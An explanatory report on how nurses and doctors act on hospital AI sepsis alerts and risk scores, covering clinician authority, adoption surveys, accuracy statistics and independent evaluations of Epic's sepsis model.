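# Clinician trust in hospital AI tools: how nurses and doctors act on outputs they cannot inspect

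## Which AI tools hospitals use and who acts on them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a score, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. It usually runs inside the electronic health record, the digital chart of a patient's test results, vital signs, medications and notes. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, and more recently have added models trained on past patients' records and language models that write and summarise text. Nurses and doctors have different authority to act on the results, so a nurse may have to wait for an order before responding to an alert that a doctor could act on at once.

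### Who may decide what

In the United States, state law and hospital policy determine what nurses may do on their own. A registered nurse may examine a patient, repeat the vital signs, watch more closely and call for help without anyone's permission. To start a drug or intravenous fluid, a nurse generally needs an order from a physician or another clinician who can prescribe, such as a nurse practitioner. Hospitals shorten the wait with protocols, which are steps that physicians approve in advance and a nurse may begin for any patient who meets the criteria. The charge nurse, who runs a unit for the shift and assigns its patients, can tell a bedside nurse to start a protocol but usually has no more authority than other nurses to order a different treatment.

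In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, recounted caring for an elderly woman who had arrived by ambulance with very low blood pressure. A computer flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and refused, fearing that her kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it would end up in her lungs. He could not prescribe an alternative himself, but a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

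### What the tools hand over, and to whom

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. When the score passes a set level, called the alert threshold, the system notifies the bedside nurse, the charge nurse, a physician, or a rapid-response team that goes to patients who are getting worse. Hospitals commonly use these scores for sepsis, general deterioration and falls. How much a nurse can do alone depends on the condition. If a patient is likely to fall, the nurse can lower the bed, switch on a bed alarm and check on the patient more often. Nurses can also act alone to prevent bedsores, because turning a patient in bed does not ordinarily need a doctor's order. Mount Sinai in New York has a model for predicting bedsores that a wound-care nurse proposed. Nurses can do less alone about sepsis, because it is treated with antibiotics and fluids,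 for which they soon need either a protocol or a prescriber.

Some hospitals place a remote team between the software and the ward. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that a central monitoring team generates alerts and that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. The remote staff cannot examine the patient themselves. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes a similar arrangement, in which a virtual nurse sends a ward nurse to check on someone at risk of falling. The ward nurse never learns the virtual nurse's name or location. The ward nurse, Susan, is a fictional composite based on what real nurses told Wells and Park, so her shift illustrates the work but does not show how common any part of it is.

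Software that analyzes medical images is mostly for physicians. It may outline a suspicious spot on a chest scan, or move a brain scan with a possible bleed up the queue. The radiologist decides what the report will say and signs it, and the treating physician decides what to do about the findings. Bedside nurses generally become involved later, when they receive that physician's orders.

Nurses also act on alerts from wearable monitors. UC Davis Health in California tried the BioButton, a small chest sensor that continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. According to Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, the alerts nurses received flagged a change in vital signs without specifics. A nurse can't treat a patient based on such an alert alone, but can go to the bedside, repeat the measurements and call a physician. UC Davis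 ran the device alongside its existing monitors and decided against adopting it.

Other tools produce text. Ambient documentation software listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. Nurses at the University of California describe record software that suggests the next sentence or two from data already in the chart, which the nurse then confirms or rejects. Whoever signs a note may accept or change the draft without anyone else's approval, and is responsible for it as part of the record. If the draft is an order, a nurse may spot an error in it, but a prescriber has to authorise the treatment.

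Staffing tools concern the nurse's own work. An acuity score estimates how much nursing care each patient needs, and managers or charge nurses use it to decide how many nurses a shift needs and who takes which patients. The bedside nurse often gets an assignment without seeing the score behind it. In Wells and Park's composite, Susan spends a week looking for someone on staff who has the power to override the scheduling system. A charge nurse may be able to rearrange assignments within a shift, but adding another nurse usually requires a manager.

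### Fixed rules and models that learn

Hospitals scored patients' risk long before they used machine learning. The Modified Early Warning Score gives points for abnormal vital signs, such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure, and the Braden scale rates the risk of bedsores from items such as mobility and nutrition. Experts chose the criteria and points for both, and a nurse can add up either score by hand and see how each item affected it.

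A machine-learning model is instead built from the records of past patients, including their outcomes. A training program, rather than a person, sets how much weight each measurement gets, and there may be hundreds of weights. It adjusts them until the model's scores separate, as well as they can, the patients who developed the condition from those who did not. The hospital then runs the finished model on new patients. On a nurse's screen, the result can still look just like an early warning score, with a number in a column, perhaps in red.

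Some models that learn from data are simple enough for a person to read. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, may weigh a dozen factors and fit on a page. Surveys differ on which readable tools they count as AI. Wells and Park left the Modified Early Warning Score and the Braden scale out of their inventory of nursing AI. The federal survey of American hospitals defines "predictive AI" more broadly and includes models that use traditional statistical methods.

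### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. But a nurse looking at an alert needs to know how likely the flagged patient is to have sepsis. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

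The positive predictive value falls when the condition is rare, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the tool would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so the positive predictive value drops to about 7%. A hospital can also lower the alert threshold, which tends to catch more of the patients the model would otherwise miss but produces more false alerts. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alerts but miss more patients.

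The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients before anyone has chosen a threshold. Pairing each of the 50 patients who have sepsis with each of the 950 who do not gives 47,500 pairs. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 40,375 of them, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The calculation only compares patients who have the condition with patients who do not, so the AUROC does not depend on how rare the condition is. A vendor can therefore truthfully report 0.85 while nurses on the ward see about seven false alerts for every three true ones, as in the table above.

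### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's attitude that a tool can be depended on, and reliance is acting on its output. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the evidence on clinicians and AI measures only one of them. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with a log of alerts and orders.

Trust and reliance differ most clearly where a hospital requires staff to respond to a tool. Mitchell said that his colleagues in Modesto have trouble trusting the monitoring team's alerts but must evaluate each one. Counting their responses would show heavy reliance, but it would be wrong to infer confidence from that. The opposite also happens, when a doctor thinks well of a tool but is too busy to open it.

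More reliance is not always better. Of the 135 flagged patients in the table, 40 had sepsis and 95 did not. A nurse who treated all of them for sepsis would follow 95 wrong alerts, which is overreliance. A colleague who dismissed every alert would reject 40 correct ones, which is underreliance. The consequences of these mistakes depend on the action taken. Walking to the bedside to take a blood pressure after each of the 95 false alarms would use up time, but giving fluids each time could harm some patients.

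### How many hospitals, doctors and nurses use AI

The best figures on hospitals' use of AI come from a survey that the American Hospital Association runs with federal funding. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The 2026 questionnaire still includes questions on AI, so the series should continue (American Hospital Association, 2026).

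Use of predictive AI varied widely between hospitals. Among those in a multi-hospital system, 86% used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The rate was 96% for large hospitals and 56% for rural ones. Use also varied by health record vendor, with 90% of the market leader's customers having predictive AI, compared with 50% of other vendors' customers. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% got at least some of their models from their record vendor. Many hospitals seem to acquire AI as part of a record system they already own.

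Predictive AI in this survey also covers forecasts of missed appointments and help with billing, which grew fastest. About nine in ten of the hospitals that used predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Since 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, roughly two thirds of all American hospitals made such predictions. Fewer than half of the hospitals using predictive AI had models that recommend treatments. The survey's response rate was 51%. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for size, ownership and similar traits, but they could not correct for the possibility that hospitals that used AI were more likely to respond. The survey also counts a hospital with one model the same as a hospital with fifty.

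Tools that write text were less common in the same 2024 survey. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their health record and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. These figures are probably out of date. *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*, in the same publication, reported that in 2025 the research firm KLAS found ambient speech tools in 79% of the organisations it surveyed, though KLAS asked a different set of organisations a different question.

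The American Medical Association has surveyed doctors about AI every year since 2023, most recently in 2026. Its article *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, with an average of 2.3 uses each. The most common uses are summaries of medical research and clinical documentation. Accounts of the survey differ. *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, gives a sample of 1,692 and describes the 81% as "awareness or use", whereas TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives a sample of 2,051 and a rate of 72%. In both accounts a large majority of physicians use AI for something, but neither figure measures how many act on a risk score.

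In *Nurses' daily AI use doubles*, Twenter (2026) reported in October that nurses' daily use had doubled to 32%. The number matches a March survey by the polling firm Ipsos for Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells clinical reference products. But in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, 32% is the share of nurses who use generative AI several times a day, up from 16% in 2025. The share who use it at least once a day is 44%. For doctors, the two figures are 38% and 52%. The sample included only 152 nurses, recruited from online panels (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 32% would be about seven points either way.

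The nurses in that survey used AI mainly to work with text. They summarised medical literature or analysed data (43%), wrote patient education materials (41%) and checked drug interactions (37%). Smaller shares used it to communicate with patients who do not speak English or to draft handoffs and notes. A question about generative AI would not capture nurses who receive sepsis alerts but never use a chatbot.

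Differences in wording probably explain much of the variation among the other surveys. Incredible Health, a nurse recruitment company, surveyed 2,240 American nurses. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports that 44% used AI, up from 15% in 2025, but only 13% named clinical decision support among their uses. Black Book Research asked 202 nurses in August 2026 about particular kinds of tool and found much higher use. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 66% used predictive risk alerts, 59% worked with staffing and acuity algorithms, and 51% used ambient documentation. The Black Book sample is small, and its nurses may work in hospitals with more AI than most, but I doubt that sampling alone explains the gap between 13% and 66%. Many nurses who receive alerts from a model may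 not think of that as using AI.

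## How a risk score becomes an instruction at the bedside

A sepsis alert typically involves seven steps. Staff enter data in the record, software computes a score, the score crosses the alert threshold, the system sends an alert, the alert triggers a protocol, someone gives an order, and a nurse documents the response. Hospitals differ in the details and may merge some steps. Clinicians have more say at some steps than at others, and some information about the patient is lost between steps.

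### From the chart to the alert

Nurses have considerable discretion over the data the software receives. They can check a patient more often than the hospital requires, and they choose what to write in their notes. The software has no access to anything they leave out. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that records miss, for example, how patients answer questions and how they walk.

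Some risk models draw on what nurses write and do. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives the example of a patient whose heart rate climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours. The sepsis software in his example combines that trend with the nurse's free-text notes and the patient's medical history. Columbia University's Concern model scores patients by how often nurses check on them and what kind of checks they make, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*.

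Nobody on the ward can change how the score is calculated, because the developers have already decided which data the model uses and which condition it predicts. The model turns many measurements into one number, so two patients can get the same score for different reasons, one for a fever and a fast pulse, the other for abnormal blood tests. The score also leaves out the effects of treatment. A sepsis model may use the fact that a patient is on dialysis to estimate whether she has sepsis, but it does not estimate whether fluids would hurt her.

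The hospital or the vendor sets the alert threshold, and a bedside nurse usually can't change it. If the threshold is 0.6, a patient who scores 0.61 and a patient who scores 0.95 set off the same alert. Unless the screen shows the score, the nurse can't tell a borderline case from an extreme one.

The alert then goes to whoever the hospital has chosen to receive it, perhaps a triage nurse who is assessing another patient. The screen may show only "sepsis alert" when the model estimated a 30% chance of sepsis. The recipient can still decide how quickly to respond, unless hospital policy sets a time limit.

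### From the alert to the order

Physicians wrote the protocol before the patient arrived, with a typical septic patient in mind, and what they put in it determines how much discretion bedside staff have. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest a "code sepsis" protocol, in which a positive screen brings staff from several disciplines to the bedside to discuss the patient and speed up diagnosis and treatment. The evidence for this is of low certainty, but the discussion lets staff consider information the score left out. In a promotional story by the hospital company HCA Healthcare (2019), a nurse called a code sepsis after an alert from its SPOT software, and laboratory tests and intravenous lines quickly followed.

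A protocol can also have the nurse start treatment straight away, but this may give every alert the same weight. The guidelines panel varies its advice with how likely infection is. For a patient who may have sepsis but is not in shock, it suggests a rapid investigation, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, it suggests holding off on antibiotics and watching the patient closely.

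Unless the protocol already authorises the nurse to start treatment, a prescriber decides. A prescriber ordering by phone has only the chart and the nurse's report. In either case, the nurse can still refuse to start the fluids and ask a physician to reconsider.

Afterwards, the nurse documents the treatment or the reason for withholding it. If the form offers only a short list of reasons, the nurse may have to record a long bedside argument as a single word. Hospitals also use these records to measure compliance. *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI*, an American Hospital Association case study of a triage tool from the AI company Mednition, reports that the California hospital raised its SEP-1 compliance from 54% to 90% after pairing the tool with a nurse-led protocol. SEP-1 is Medicare's measure of whether hospitals complete a set of sepsis tests and treatments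 on time. The increase means that more patients received the listed steps, but not necessarily that each patient needed all of them.

### Adam Hart's refusal

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, has worked at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson for 14 years. A few years ago, he was helping in the emergency department and listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart objected after the protocol had started but before anyone had carried it out.

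Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. This is a tube into a large vein that connects people with kidney failure to a machine that cleans their blood. Hart warned that the usual large dose of fluid might be more than the patient's body could handle and could flood her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the escalating argument, stepped in and ordered dopamine instead.

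All of this is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that the hospital could not comment on a specific case. The article does not include the charge nurse's or the physician's version, or report whether the woman had sepsis, how much fluid the protocol called for, or how she fared.

The article attributes the flag to the hospital's AI system but does not name the product or identify the kind of model. The system may have learned from past patients or applied fixed rules, since even a simple rule can flag very low blood pressure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374*, an entry in a public catalogue of reported AI failures, calls the alert only "purportedly" AI-generated. The case is therefore weak evidence about machine learning, but better evidence of how staff can come to treat an alert as an order, which could happen with any kind of software.

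### Would the fluids have harmed her?

Hart's fear was reasonable, but it is debatable how dangerous fluids are for septic patients on dialysis. The guidelines panel suggests giving septic patients whose organs are getting too little blood at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. For a 70-kilogram patient, that is 2.1 litres. The panel rates the evidence as low certainty and asks clinicians to consider the individual patient. According to the review *Fluids in sepsis*, the 30-millilitre figure comes from the average amount that patients in clinical trials had received before researchers assigned them to a treatment.

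The best support for Hart comes from Jorda, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*. They reanalysed CLOVERS, an American trial that randomly assigned patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to either more fluid or less fluid and earlier vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Death rates were similar in the two groups overall, but among the 89 patients on dialysis, 21 of the 45 assigned to more fluid died before going home (46.7%), compared with 9 of the 44 assigned to less (20.5%).

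That difference is large, but it comes from a small group that the researchers chose to examine after the trial had ended, and they call the result hypothesis-generating. Every patient had received at least a litre of fluid before the trial assigned a treatment, and the trial excluded patients with signs of fluid overload. So the trial tested how much more fluid to give after the first litre, whereas Hart objected to the initial fluids.

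Specialists read this evidence differently. A commentary from University of Maryland Emergency Medicine concludes that there is probably now enough evidence to favour vasopressors over fluids for patients in septic shock who have advanced kidney disease. Yaxley, Lesser and Campbell (2025), in *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, are more cautious. They found no prospective studies designed to test fluids in dialysis patients. In several studies of past records, septic dialysis patients who received more fluid were no more likely to die or need a breathing tube than those who received less. These studies could have missed some harm, because doctors may have given more fluid to the patients who seemed best able to tolerate it.

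Extra fluid can build up in a patient's lungs, as Hart feared. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to receive either more fluid, or less fluid with earlier vasopressors. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. But this complication occurred in 5.0% of the patients assigned to more fluid, compared with 0.6% of the others. The trial was not specific to dialysis patients, whose risk may be higher.

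The charge nurse also had good reason to hurry. *Sepsis in end-stage renal disease patients* (Bou Chebl, Tamim and colleagues, 2021) found that septic intensive care patients with kidney failure were more likely to die than other septic patients. The catheter was another reason to suspect sepsis. *Sepsis in hemodialysis patients* (Abou Dagher, Harmouche and colleagues, 2015) studied 90 dialysis patients at one hospital and found that infected dialysis catheters were the most common source of bacteria in the blood. The physician's choice of drug is also open to question, since the 2026 guidelines recommend norepinephrine ahead of dopamine, though the article does not give the physician's reasons.

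### Why a correct probability does not settle treatment

Even if the software had estimated the woman's chance of sepsis exactly right, Hart and the charge nurse could still have disagreed about the fluids, because the decision also depends on how fluids would affect her.

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating a patient who does not, both measured on the same scale and compared with not treating. On average, treatment gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H. It pays when the gain is larger than the cost, which works out to:

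p > H / (H + B)

If B is 1 and H is 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If B is 1 and H is 1.5, it is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. These values of B and H are illustrative. In the previous section's invented hospital, about 30% of flagged patients had sepsis, so the alert alone would be enough reason to give the first treatment but not the second.

A single sepsis alert may set off a blood test, antibiotics and fluids. Each has its own harms and benefits, and so its own threshold. A blood test usually does little harm, so it can be worthwhile at a probability of sepsis that would not justify a large dose of fluid. A protocol that starts all three whenever the score passes 0.6 ignores these differences.

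A danger specific to one patient can raise H and lower B at the same time. Suppose fluid overload would do a dialysis patient 0.6 units of harm on this scale, whether or not she has sepsis. If her H would otherwise be 0.1 and her B 1, the overload raises H to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.4, so the threshold rises from 9% to 64%. Even if her catheter doubled the probability of sepsis from 30% to 60%, fluids would not be worth giving. If the overload did 1 unit of harm instead of 0.6, B would be zero, and even a certain diagnosis would not justify giving fluids.

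The rule greatly simplifies the decision. It compares treating with not treating, but the physician in Hart's case had a third option, dopamine. When another treatment would provide much of the same benefit, the fluids add less, which lowers B further. Clinicians can also wait for a test result if the patient is stable enough. The rule needs a true probability, and many scores are not true probabilities. A model can rank patients well, and so have a high AUROC, even if far fewer than 60% of the patients who score 0.6 have sepsis.

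### Who gets the alert first

Hospitals can send an alert to the bedside nurse, to a physician, or to a remote team that screens it first. This choice affects how much work the alerts create and whether anyone weighs the dangers to that patient before treatment starts.

A bedside nurse can usually examine the patient first, and might notice something the score did not account for, such as a dialysis catheter. But the nurse also has to handle every false alarm. In the invented hospital, the software sent 135 alerts for 1,000 patients, and 95 of them were false. At ten minutes each, checking all 135 would take more than 22 hours of nursing time. A nurse who does find sepsis still needs a protocol or a prescriber to treat it, and the warning may not reach the prescriber. Negron's *Electronic Medical Record Error Leads To Accidental Discharge Of Sepsis Patient* describes an emergency room where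 the warning went only to the nurse, who assumed the doctor already knew. The doctor never learned of it, and the hospital discharged the patient. The account comes from a company that supplies expert witnesses, so it is weak evidence that the event happened as described, but such a failure is easy to imagine.

A physician who receives the alert directly can order treatment or decide against it without waiting for a nurse to relay it. But the physician may be covering several wards and be far from the patient. A physician who relies on the chart alone will miss anything that wasn't recorded, while phoning the ward for an assessment hands much of the work back to the nurse.

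A remote team that screens alerts can spare the ward some false ones. Suppose it correctly dismisses 50 of the 95 false alerts and mistakenly dismisses 2 of the 40 true ones. The ward nurses then get 83 alerts, of which 38, or 46%, are true, compared with 30% before. The hospital still has to pay someone to review all 135, and two patients with sepsis depend on a ward nurse noticing their condition without an alert. Screening also delays the alerts that get through, which matters more for a patient who arrives in shock than for one who is slowly getting worse.

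Remote screening also changes who has authority. Remote staff can dismiss an alert without seeing the patient, but the bedside nurse may be unable to dismiss the alerts they pass on. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, estimated that roughly half of the remote team's alerts are false. He said staff must evaluate every one, which pulls nurses away from patients the hospital already considers high risk.

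### Supporting judgment and requiring a response

Hospitals usually describe these tools as aids to judgment. The spokesperson for Hart's hospital called AI "one of the many tools that supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams. Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that its monitoring tools support clinicians and that care teams make the decisions.

Kaiser's statement is compatible with the policy Mitchell described. A nurse who must evaluate a patient after every alert can still conclude that the patient needs no treatment, but cannot choose to use that time for something else. The order Hart described went further, because the charge nurse cited the alert as the reason to start a treatment over his objection.

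A nurse at UC Davis Medical Center and the hospital disagree about what the hospital's policy was. Melissa Beebe, the oncology nurse who also questioned the BioButton sensor there, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukemia. She was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm had failed to account for his leukemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, Beebe said hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood, despite the cost and the risk of infection, and the test came back negative for sepsis. The test may still have been justified, because a blood draw can be worthwhile even when sepsis is fairly unlikely.

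UC Davis told the Journal that such protocols are recommended but not required, and that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. Beebe also described calling a physician, but as asking for permission rather than exercising judgment. Following the protocol takes less effort than departing from it, so a busy nurse with mild doubts may well draw the blood, even where the written policy leaves the decision open.

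## How often the alerts are right

A nurse who has answered many false alerts has some reason to doubt the next one, though how much depends on the tool. The most thoroughly tested tool is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health record company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Most independent tests of version 1 were unfavourable. Version 2 ranks patients by risk more accurately, but most of its alerts are still false. Researchers have reported fewer deaths with a few other tools.

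### The 2021 test at Michigan

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of version 1 on their hospital's patients. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital set the alert threshold at 6, within the range Epic recommended. According to NHLBI, the federal institute for heart, lung and blood research, the researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019 and found sepsis in 2,552. Scores reached the threshold in 6,971 hospitalisations, including 843 of those with sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

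| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients in all, so its positive predictive value was 12%, and staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 5.4% of the unflagged patients had sepsis, so the alert did carry some information. But a nurse who relaxed when there was no alert would have been falsely reassured about roughly two thirds of the sepsis cases.

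Many of the 843 correct alerts would also have made little difference, because clinicians were already treating the patient. Only 183 were for patients who did not get antibiotics promptly, or one in every 38 alerts overall.

Epic had reported better results, partly because it identified sepsis cases using billing codes, while the Michigan team used criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. No blood test can establish who has sepsis, so every accuracy figure depends on a definition that experts still debate.

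Other hospitals' results for version 1 were mostly poor too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were right. Researchers at Northwell Health later pooled the results of outside tests of several Epic tools. TechTarget reports that the sepsis model's AUROC in that review was 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The review covered studies up to August 2025, so it doesn't include the large tests of version 2 published in 2026.

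### How the positive predictive value depends on prevalence

A short formula shows how much the positive predictive value (PPV) depends on how common sepsis is. Let p be the share of patients who have sepsis, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Out of N patients, N × p have sepsis, and the tool correctly flags N × p × s of them. The remaining N × (1 − p) do not have sepsis, and the tool wrongly flags a share 1 − c of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N:

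PPV = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

In the Michigan data, prevalence (p) was 6.6%, sensitivity (s) was 33% and specificity (c) was 82.9%. True alerts therefore made up 2.2% of all hospitalisations and false alerts 15.9%, which gives a positive predictive value of 2.2/18.1, or 12%. If the same model ran on a ward where sepsis was twice as common, at 13.3%, true alerts would rise to 4.4% and false alerts would fall to 14.8%. The positive predictive value would nearly double to 4.4/19.2, or 23%, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

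This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for every group of patients, but they often vary. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. Overall, 3.3% of patients had sepsis, and the model's sensitivity was 62%, its specificity 87.6% and its positive predictive value 14.5%. Among patients over 69, sepsis was about twice as common, at 7%. Using the overall sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 27% for these patients, but the actual figure was 13.7% because specificity among them was only 67.8%. Older patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood tests for other reasons, which probably explains many of the extra false alarms.

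Accuracy also varies between hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, version 1 of the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. So a cancer nurse may have good reason to trust a sepsis alert less than a clinician in another hospital's general emergency department does, even if both hospitals use the same software.

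### Alerts that repeat what the doctor suspects

An alert can be correct and still arrive too late to be useful. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders go into the health record, which the model uses to calculate its score. Patients with such orders are more likely to have sepsis, so the score rises and triggers an alert. An evaluator who checks only whether the patient had sepsis will count the alert as a success, even though the doctor learned nothing new from it. Version 1 of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so this could easily have happened.

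In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from late predictions. They calculated the model's accuracy on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate (a blood test that helps show whether organs are getting enough oxygen) as signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

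| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With only the earliest scores, the model did no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* took the 0.87 to mean that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, but an AUROC measures ranking, not the share of patients correctly identified.

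Some of the fall occurs because the record contains few test results early in a stay, so any model has less to work with. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the shortage of data affected it but that it also relied partly on clinicians' suspicions.

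Ostermayer and colleagues' results are similar. In their emergency departments, the median warning time was zero minutes, so half the alerts came no earlier than the onset of sepsis. The formal onset may itself be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use. An alert could therefore come several hours before the formal onset but after a doctor would have started antibiotics.

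### Epic's reply

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review in 2024 that other organisations had used the same model in clinical practice, with different workflows, and had published good results. The spokesperson cited a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis, and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner without more antibiotic use. This is a fair answer, because patients could benefit from a mediocre model if staff respond to it well, but the two figures are not equally strong evidence.

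The 44% comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that the study had a high potential for bias because it used billing codes to identify sepsis patients. An alert makes staff look harder for sepsis, so they may start to record milder cases. Suppose a hospital used to record sepsis in 100 patients a year, of whom 20 died, and now also records it in 50 patients with milder illness, of whom 2 die. The death rate drops from 20% to about 15% even if the alert has not saved anyone.

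The claim about antibiotics has better support. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Clinicians and pharmacists saw the model's warnings for only some patients. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without. Because patients were assigned at random, the two groups were probably similar at the start. But the trial included only about 600 patients, and many hospitals do not send warnings to a pharmacist as well as the treating clinician.

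Epic also told Scientific American that it had released a second version, which it says performs better.

### Version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, which combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

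Independent researchers agree that version 2 is better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had trained version 2 on local records. To make results comparable, the researchers set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

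| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
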